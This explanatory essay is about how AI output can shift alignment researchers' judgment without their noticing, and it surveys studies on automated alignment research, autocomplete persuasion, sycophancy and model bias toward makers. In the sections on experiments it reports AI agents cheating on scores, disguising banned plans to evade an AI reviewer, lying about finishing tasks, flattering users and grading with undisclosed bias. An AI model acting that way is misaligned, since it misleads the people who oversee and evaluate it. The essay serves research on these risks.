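# Epistemic hygiene for alignment researchers who use AI in their own work

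## Why does AI influence on alignment researchers' judgment matter?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to test whether they do. It includes developing training methods that make chatbots less prone to flattery, testing models for lying or cheating, and judging whether a new model is safe enough overall to release. Some projects now use automated alignment research, in which AI agents (language models that can run code, use tools and work for hours on their own) do a large share of the work. The agents read the literature, propose methods, run experiments and write up the results.

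The people who judge such work often get help from the same kind of system. A researcher may ask a model to summarise a long report, check an analysis or argue the other side, and the answer then partly shapes her view. This often improves her judgment, since the model may have spotted something she missed. But part of the change may come from wording, order or emphasis rather than evidence, and she may be unable to tell which part. *Undetected AI influence* means a change in a person's judgment that an AI's output causes and that the person either does not notice or wrongly credits to the evidence. *Epistemic hygiene* means routine practices that keep beliefs tied to evidence, such as writing down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. People adopt them because they cannot reliably tell when their beliefs have drifted from the evidence.

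### What the agents did, and what people decided

The more alignment research still relies on human judgment, the more AI influence on that judgment matters. Two experiments from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give a fairly concrete picture. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for a future AI that people can no longer fully check. The score, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the student ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and got 0.23. The agents, with a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas, reached 0.97 in five more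 days for about $18,000.

That number somewhat overstates the result. The best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). Anthropic then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and saw no statistically significant gain, though it thinks this may be because the trial was crude and tested only one idea. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the student to pick that, bypassing the teacher. Anthropic's staff caught this and disqualified the entry. Staff had also chosen the problem, because it has one objective measure of success, and had given each agent a vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents all drifted towards similar ideas.

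Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took on a wider range of problems in August 2026. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, among them deception, hallucination and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it for about half an hour and send the trained model to a separate evaluator. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator computed

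(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved. A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by excelling on one and neglecting the rest.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Twenty-eight safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers submitted each idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues note both limitations and do not treat the result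 as a direct comparison.

People still did a good deal. They chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, reading about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark before admitting it. They set the rules about cheating, though another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 enforced them. (A later scan flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In eight cases the agent had tried to slip a banned plan past the AI reviewer in disguise.)

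Chen and colleagues also had to decide what the results meant. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the winning methods all passed that check. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were small enough that drops of this size were within the margin of error. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing changed. A reader who saw only "passed the capability check" in an AI's summary would get a more favorable picture than the results support.

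### The case for expecting errors that reviewers miss

After its April experiment, Anthropic suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry that evaluation may fail without anyone noticing. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. They imagine a programme in which each generation of agents helps people research the alignment of the next. The programme ends with a safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an overall judgment of how likely a model is to be safe to deploy. In their version, this is the probability that the model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research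 are not scheming. Deliberate sabotage is a separate worry. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found none in four models, but warns that a model might sabotage research only where it was confident of escaping notice.

The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks are not always a problem, since people are very good at judging whether a picture shows a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is *systematically* flawed, because reviewers then tend to err in the same direction and adding more of them doesn't help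 much. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light waves.

At least two such tasks are central to alignment. First, researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They study stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal. Second, they must combine many results that share assumptions into one assessment. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the error undermines all ten, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

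Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot:

- Training rewards output that people approve of. Where people judge badly, the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes unlike human mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so tip off the model under test. A reviewer may not think to look for that.
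- Agents share weights, training data and training processes, so their errors go together more than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents can produce far more research than people do, and a larger pile of evidence has more hidden connections among its parts.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The reason most relevant to a researcher's judgment is that AIs are trained for approval. This training may make an AI's report convincing whether or not it is right, even if nobody intends that.

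AI influence on researchers' judgment would matter less in physics, where later work exposes bad ideas. Physicists abandoned the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity. Alignment has no safe version of that process. If an assessment of a model is too optimistic, a company may deploy the model before anyone finds the mistake, and a catastrophe may be what reveals it.

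The evidence that current models produce flawed work is solid. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are relatively easy to catch today. The claim that reviewers will miss future errors is a forecast. Their paper also doesn't measure whether reading an AI's output shifts a reviewer's opinion, though experiments on opinion shifts can partly fill that gap.

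The paper also argues that the obvious remedies, which are better judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation, are likely to be insufficient because human judgment is fundamentally limited. Epistemic hygiene is a similar remedy, so by this argument it can be at most a partial fix.

### Benchmarks and normal science

Chen and colleagues write that in their experiments, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This offers real protection against AI influence, because the evaluator scores only the trained model, so an agent gains no points by writing a persuasive account of its method.

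This protection is limited, though, because somebody chose the benchmarks, some of them use a language model as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded the main study's open-ended audits. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more careful in the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They leave "reliably" out of the title and credit "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". They also cite Bowkis and colleagues in saying that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, so the two teams hardly disagree. Even when a benchmark settles that a score went up, it is still a fuzzy question whether the score is a good sign about the model in use.

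The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a broader reason for optimism in an April 2025 essay. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to raise a measured number. In the second, which he calls normal science, no single number settles the matter, but researchers run experiments, draw predictions from rival interpretations of the results, and test them with further experiments. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, where people think and argue but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. Humanity has a good record of evaluating work in physics and biology, so he expects it to do reasonably well here too, at least for AI research at the level of top human experts.

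He concedes that a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that a system is safe, is at least partly a conceptual project, since somebody has to combine separate pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. He hopes that this won't take much new conceptual work for AI researchers at human-expert level. He also observes that people have some assurance that a human colleague was mostly trying to get the work right, and that they may find such assurance harder to get about an AI.

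It matters a lot which science alignment resembles. Carlsmith compares the empirical part of alignment research with physics, biology and neuroscience. Bowkis and colleagues cite psychology as a warning, since hypotheses there are hard to verify and errors persist. At first glance, whether a model will be honest when nobody is testing it seems more like a question in psychology.

### Where staff judgment carries weight today

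Companies already rely on this kind of judgment when they decide what safeguards a model needs. In February 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, a threshold that brings extra safety obligations. The model had maxed out most of the automated tests, so they could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks) that it based its decision primarily on a survey of sixteen technical staff.

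The survey question was whether, with more than 50% probability, three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model would make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection, and the result in the card is 0 of 16.

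Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five, who may well have misread the question, but the card describes no such follow-up with the eleven who gave the reassuring answer. The procedure could therefore move the count in only one direction. Anthropic also hadn't fixed in advance what result would rule the capability out, though it openly acknowledged that its case was weaker than for any earlier model. The question concerned capability, not honesty, and nothing in the card suggests that an AI swayed anyone's answer. But the episode shows how few opinions such a judgment can depend on. If the model's own output had influenced even a handful of the sixteen answers, nobody could have detected it from the total.

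By August the written assessments had grown much longer, but they still depended on judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two that the possibility is unlikely and two that it is somewhat unlikely. To combine these into "very unlikely", someone has to judge how far the four lines of evidence share the same blind spots, which is the aggregation problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The report also has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so an AI's opinion is now part of what readers of the assessment take in.

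METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same argument in a relatively lightweight review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The two groups of experts reached roughly the same conclusion for different reasons, which is less reassuring than if they had also agreed on the reasons.

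For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Even with this access, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When evidence is this open to interpretation, the way somebody presents it can matter a good deal.

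### Forty honesty tests

Suppose a researcher must judge whether 40 honesty tests show that her company's next model will be honest in use. An AI agent designed the tests, ran them and wrote the report. After reading the report, she raises her probability that the model will be honest in use from 60% to 85%.

There may be a clear answer to whether the model passed test 17, but it is a fuzzier question whether 40 passes are much evidence of how it behaves in situations that no test covers. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training agents, using honesty tests as their example. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations learns how models behave inside those evaluations, so if the evaluations measure honesty badly, the agent may too.

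We can't tell from the change in her confidence alone whether the AI misled her. Her odds went from 1.5 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, so reading the report multiplied them by a little under four. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, that shift is right if what she learned was almost four times as likely to turn up with an honest model as with a dishonest one. If the test results are that strong as evidence, the agent has persuaded her legitimately, and a rule against reading its report would only have kept that evidence from her.

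But suppose the results deserve a factor of two. That would take her from 60% to 75%. The other ten points then came from somewhere else, perhaps from a confident summary, or from a soothing explanation of the one odd transcript. If she believes that the results alone carried her to 85%, this is undetected influence. It would still be undetected influence if the model later proved perfectly honest, because a bad route can lead to a true belief. Conversely, if the agent mis-scored a dozen tests and she reasoned impeccably from the wrong scores, her trouble is faulty evidence, and better control over her own reactions won't fix it. (The two can mix. The agent chose which 40 tests to run, and that choice shaped her view before she read a word.)

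Different practices might help her prevent, detect or correct a shift in her judgment, and it is easy to confuse these purposes. Reading the raw transcripts before the agent's summary could *prevent* some of the shift, since the summary would then be less likely to influence how she reads them. A dated note of her 60% estimate and her reasons can help her *detect* a shift. It will show that she moved 25 points, but not how much of that change the evidence justified. The note alone may make her doubt her 85%, but to *correct* it she needs a better estimate, such as one from a colleague who worked from the results without the agent's commentary.

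## How does AI change what a person thinks without their noticing?

The researcher who went from 60% to 85% after reading about the 40 honesty tests could have gained her extra ten points in several ways. She may have drafted her notes with the AI's suggested wording, read its conclusion before forming her own, or told it what she suspected and got an answer that agreed. The AI may also have steered her towards some questions and away from others. Researchers have run experiments on most of these effects, though mainly with members of the public writing about politics or their private quarrels. In some experiments, the model was deliberately biased, which makes an effect easier to find but leaves open how large it is in everyday use.

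### Suggested wording

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw phrases of about 24 words appear as they typed, and could accept them with the tab key. These phrases came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour standardised testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

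Everyone then answered a survey, which included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had written with the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than people who had written alone. That is about the same as if half of them had moved one step toward the AI's side, such as from "not sure" to a mild yes.

The autocomplete also changed people's attitudes more than a list of the same arguments did, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to have an effect beyond that of learning new arguments. Timing may account for part of the gap, since one group saw the arguments before writing and the other saw them while writing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that about 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and that their attitudes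 shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because these users chose not to accept suggestions rather than being assigned to do so.

In the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a conservative or liberal slant, depending on the topic. People moved from their earlier position towards the one the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not move.

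Most participants did not notice this. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That is a slightly flawed measure of awareness, since someone who already agreed with the suggestions might find them balanced. But most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments, and telling them about the bias did not reduce the shift in their views.

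The result extends an earlier one from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. One group had no assistant, another had an assistant that argued for social media, and a third had one that argued against it. The assistant's position influenced both what people wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they reported afterwards. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, since people who spent several minutes on their paragraphs also produced heavily influenced statements (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

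Nobody knows which psychological mechanism causes these changes in opinion. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey question. If ease of recall is the cause, listing opposing arguments might help. If people infer their opinions from their own sentences, writing those sentences without the assistant might work better.

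Both teams deliberately biased their models. Jakesch and colleagues first put a hidden instruction at the start of the text, but when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions followed the participant. So they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the last sentence the person had typed, to keep the suggestions on the intended side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and would often have gone along with the writer. The two experiments therefore show that suggested text that consistently favors one side can shift opinions without most people noticing, but they don't measure how far an ordinary assistant shifts anyone. For the researcher with the 40 tests, they suggest that co-writing her assessment with a model could affect her more than reading the model's arguments would, if the model favors one side.

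### Judging suggestions before having ideas

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after each had written about social media with an opinionated assistant. The interviewer replayed the session on screen, paused it whenever a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking.

The suggestions appeared after a typing pause of about two seconds, when writers have often stopped to think. Many participants dropped the thought they were forming and began to check whether they agreed with the new sentence. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. Judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one, and participants applied a low standard when deciding whether to accept it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions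 because they "weren't wrong". Each was acceptable by itself, but together they produced a different essay from the one the participant had in mind.

Participants nevertheless felt in full control, because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One denied any influence on the grounds that some suggestions had gone unused. Bhat and colleagues point out what this overlooks: people chose which suggestions to keep, but not which ones they saw. Even outright rejection left a mark. A participant who disliked social media kept getting cheerful suggestions, deleted them, and wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still helped to set the subject. (Three of the 19 mostly found the thing a nuisance. One, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough that no suggestion could appear.)

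To see whether the pattern held more widely, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so this was not a new replication. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had suggestions on their screens for around 110 seconds. In the team's simulation, the control group's pauses would have kept suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. People with the assistant probably spent the extra time reading and judging its suggestions.

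The team also sorted suggestions and essays into 20 topics. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Both figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because suggestions continue what a person has just typed, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

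Again, the assistant was designed to be opinionated. Bhat and colleagues think that the interruption may also occur with neutral tools, while the persuasion may depend on the slant. An agent's report differs from autocomplete because a researcher chooses when to open it, and it doesn't interrupt her sentences. But the report arrives complete, so if she reads it before forming her own explanation of an odd transcript, she will ask whether the agent's explanation is acceptable, even though several might be.

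### Agreement

Sycophancy works in the other direction, since the model follows the person's view instead of supplying one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

Researchers gave 11 production models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

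Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Compared with the other group, people whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more.

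Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the model had only echoed them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people mistakenly think of machines as more objective and expert than humans, and they cite earlier research in which people judged an algorithm fairer when its verdict favoured them. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may have made the models seem more objective because users saw little to suggest that another reading existed. In one experiment, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more the flattery affected them.

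The effect on people's judgments was about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed it came from a human or an AI. So a researcher shouldn't assume that a dry, technical answer is free of flattery.

This evidence is closer to ordinary use than the autocomplete experiments are. Cheng and colleagues did set the model in the live chats to be agreeable, but its rate of endorsement matched that of leading systems available at the time. The comparison model disapproved of what people had done, so some of the one-point gap may come from its effect on people rather than the agreeable model's. The study had no neutral model because in practice people read neutral replies as mild approval. The models in the survey, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now old, so current rates of flattery may differ.

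A researcher's self-image may well depend on a test method she invented or a prediction she made in front of colleagues, though not on whether a model passed one particular test. If she tells an AI assistant that the model's 40 passes look reassuring and asks for comments, the assistant's agreement may raise her confidence without adding any evidence. The same assistant might also agree with a colleague who suspects a flaw in the tests. Sycophancy would then push the two researchers further apart, whereas a fixed slant in the assistant would push them both in the same direction.

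### Repeated use

These experiments on writing and flattery each measured a single session, but a researcher may consult the same model many times a day. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied repeated exposure with a much simpler task. People saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether they were, on average, more happy or more sad. The right answer was "sad" exactly half the time.

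Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on answers from earlier participants, who had said "sad" 53% of the time. The classifier amplified this slight bias, answering "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then completed 300 trials, in each of which they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could change their own. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. By the last block of trials, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's were "sad". They had learned the AI's bias and were applying it to new cases on their own. People who did the same procedure with human partners did not become more biased.

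The classifier had learned its bias towards sadness from noisy human labels, which is a fairly ordinary way for an AI to acquire a bias. When the AI was accurate, people's judgment improved. Snap judgments about faces are very different from research, and a classifier that gives one-word answers is unlike a model that explains itself. Still, a researcher who reads an agent's verdicts on several hundred transcripts could plausibly begin to read the next one as the agent would, while believing that she was judging it independently.

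### Which questions get asked

An AI can change which questions a person considers even if she rejects everything it proposes. Suppose the researcher asks the agent what to check next, and it offers ten more honesty tests of the same kind. She may reject all ten as redundant, but she has still spent her afternoon thinking about which tests to add. The more useful question may be whether tests of this kind can show much about how the model behaves in use.

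Unnoticed changes in a person's thinking are hard to observe directly, because nobody records the questions the person would have asked without AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied them indirectly through US research funding. They obtained confidential grant proposals from two large universities and all public awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 2021 to 2025. They estimated from each abstract's wording how much of it a language model had written. They also measured how much its content differed from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked each year's abstracts from least to most distinctive.

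Qian and colleagues found that grant proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement went with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and about four among NIH awards. They compared each investigator only with herself, so the drop wasn't because more conventional scientists use more AI. When they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, the distinctiveness scores barely moved. This suggests that the subjects of the proposals changed, not just the style.

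The researchers in question used ordinary tools, with no bias that an experimenter had planted. The price of that realism is that the finding is an association and not a demonstrated cause. An investigator may use more AI when she is dashing off a safe follow-up proposal than when she has a strange new idea. She may also know perfectly well that she is moving towards the mainstream. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement had about a four-percentage-point better chance of funding, which would make that a sensible choice and no kind of hidden influence. (NSF showed no such link.)

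The concern seems to apply to alignment research too, since the agents in Anthropic's April experiment also drifted towards similar ideas when left to themselves. If several teams take their ideas from the same model, each may feel that it chose freely among sensible options while the field as a whole explores fewer ideas.

### Leanings about AI and its makers

Unlike most scientists who use AI, alignment researchers study AI itself, often a model from the same company as the one they consult. If the model they consult favors certain views on these subjects, it could influence their thinking even if no experimenter has deliberately biased the model.

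Several recent papers show that ordinary models are biased. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models asked for advice on investments, studies, careers or start-ups included AI in most of their lists of recommendations, and usually ranked it first when they did. When they changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to its AI counterpart, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%.

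In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model's preferences change its answers without the user knowing. In the test closest to research work, a user is choosing between an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller job at another. The user asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries, not a recommendation. The researchers varied the company names, which should not affect what the literature contains.

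Claude models answered questions about job offers differently depending on whether the user would be joining or leaving Anthropic. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to fear a duller offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured the move somewhat more when the offer came from Anthropic, scoring 60 against 53 on a scale where 100 means that the summary clearly argues for the move. The paper is real and the summaries are defensible, so a user would have to compare many answers to find the pattern. Claude Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, while the other models almost never did.

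OpenAI's models showed no such lean, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they developed most of their tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's faults. They also describe many of the biases as small.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a larger preregistered test with similar results, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. A partiality score of 1 would mean that a model was wholly favourable about its own maker and wholly unfavourable about the rest, and 0 that it treated them alike. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model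 was the least partial. That may be real progress, but newer models are also better at recognising a test, and Finke and Casper can't rule out coincidence.

These papers measured what models write, not what readers come to believe, and none tested whether models overstate or understate the dangers of AI. The autocomplete experiments suggest that slanted text can shift readers' views toward the slant, but they used a heavier slant than anyone has found in ordinary models on these subjects. Still, a small, consistent slant could add up for someone who consults the same model on every question, and colleagues who use that model would be slanted the same way.

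Betley and colleagues also tested how models grade other models' answers, a task alignment researchers routinely give them. They gave coding agents a file of questions with four answers each. One model had written every answer, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. An agent that ignored the names would pick each one 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled as an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on everyday questions, but not on the proofs. Neither agent ever mentioned the labels in the text it wrote for the user, so a researcher who had one of them grade honesty tests for two companies' models would have found nothing in its report to make her suspect bias.

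## Do expertise, warnings or careful checking protect a researcher?

Knowing her field, knowing that AI can mislead people, and questioning what it tells her all help a researcher catch answers that are plainly wrong. These defences help much less when every answer is acceptable and her view shifts anyway, so she may think she is safer from these effects than she is.

### Expertise

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She told him she wasn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". He grants that she can probably tell when the AI gets the science wrong, but argues that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has changed.

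The researcher with the 40 honesty tests could run into this too. Suppose the agent's report sorts the odd transcripts into "formatting problems" and "ambiguous questions". Her expertise may help her notice that two transcripts are in the wrong group, but it won't necessarily prompt her to ask whether some belong in a third group that the report doesn't have, such as "possible lies".

Requarth supports his argument with studies of experts, most of which did not involve AI. In one, by Northcraft and Neale (1987), estate agents valued property after seeing a listing price that the researchers had manipulated. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer on a later estimate *anchoring*. The students admitted that the price had influenced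 them, but the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

The agents had good reason to use the listing price, since it usually carries information about what a house is worth, but they wrongly believed that they hadn't used it. In another study that Requarth cites, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the obviously irrelevant roll influenced their choice. An AI's conclusion is more like the listing price because it is often informative, which makes it harder for an expert to tell how much of her own estimate came from it.

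The third study is closer to AI assistance. Fifty professional mammogram readers looked at cases with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. With the software, the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers. One possible explanation is *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's wrong output when one's own reading of the evidence would have been right. A skilled reader might have been reassured when the software left an area unmarked, and so missed a cancer they would otherwise have found. Six readers are too few to show that skill generally makes people more vulnerable. But the result is a reason to be cautious about asking an agent to flag suspicious transcripts, because a researcher may then read the unflagged ones less carefully.

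Technical knowledge of AI may not protect a researcher from overconfidence. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample who worked without AI, but they believed they had got 16.5 right. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. A second experiment, which paid 452 people for accurate self-assessment, replicated this pattern.

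Requarth concludes from this study that knowledge about AI "degraded" people's ability to judge themselves. That is too strong. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, and Fernandes and colleagues themselves call such correlations small. The other two parts of their AI literacy scale, which cover critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link with overestimation. The scale also relies on self-ratings, and people who rate their knowledge generously may rate their test scores generously too. (In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop changed how students used a model while barely changing how they rated themselves, so training may still help.)

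Another, simpler explanation for much of the overconfidence is that participants overrated ChatGPT. They guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7, so they overrated it by about as much as they overrated themselves. An alignment researcher who has measured how often her model fails at a task could avoid that error.

Two studies offer some direct evidence that certain people resist wrong AI answers better than others. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was wrong about half the time. In their first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about twice the odds of solving a puzzle when the assistant was wrong. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about a third of the odds. Beck, Eckman and colleagues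 (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted accuracy better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors.

A sharp and suspicious researcher probably catches more mistakes than the average participant. Requarth accepts that science may select for people who resist influence better. But the puzzles and the emissions figures had right answers, so both experiments tested the skill he already credits to experts. Neither tested whether the same people would notice a changed framing.

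The most useful study would follow scientists as they use AI in their own fields and look for shifts in their thinking that they hadn't noticed. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had run it. Qian and colleagues' analysis of grant proposals comes fairly close, but it could not show whether the scientists had noticed their proposals becoming more conventional. Requarth thinks anyone who claims to be an exception should have to prove it. That seems right for changes in framing, since the estate agents were just as sure of their independence.

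### Warnings

A person can know about an influence and still be subject to it. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The experimenters told some players, explicitly and repeatedly, that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. Those players still rated both their own performance and the computer's competence higher than players who got generic feedback did.

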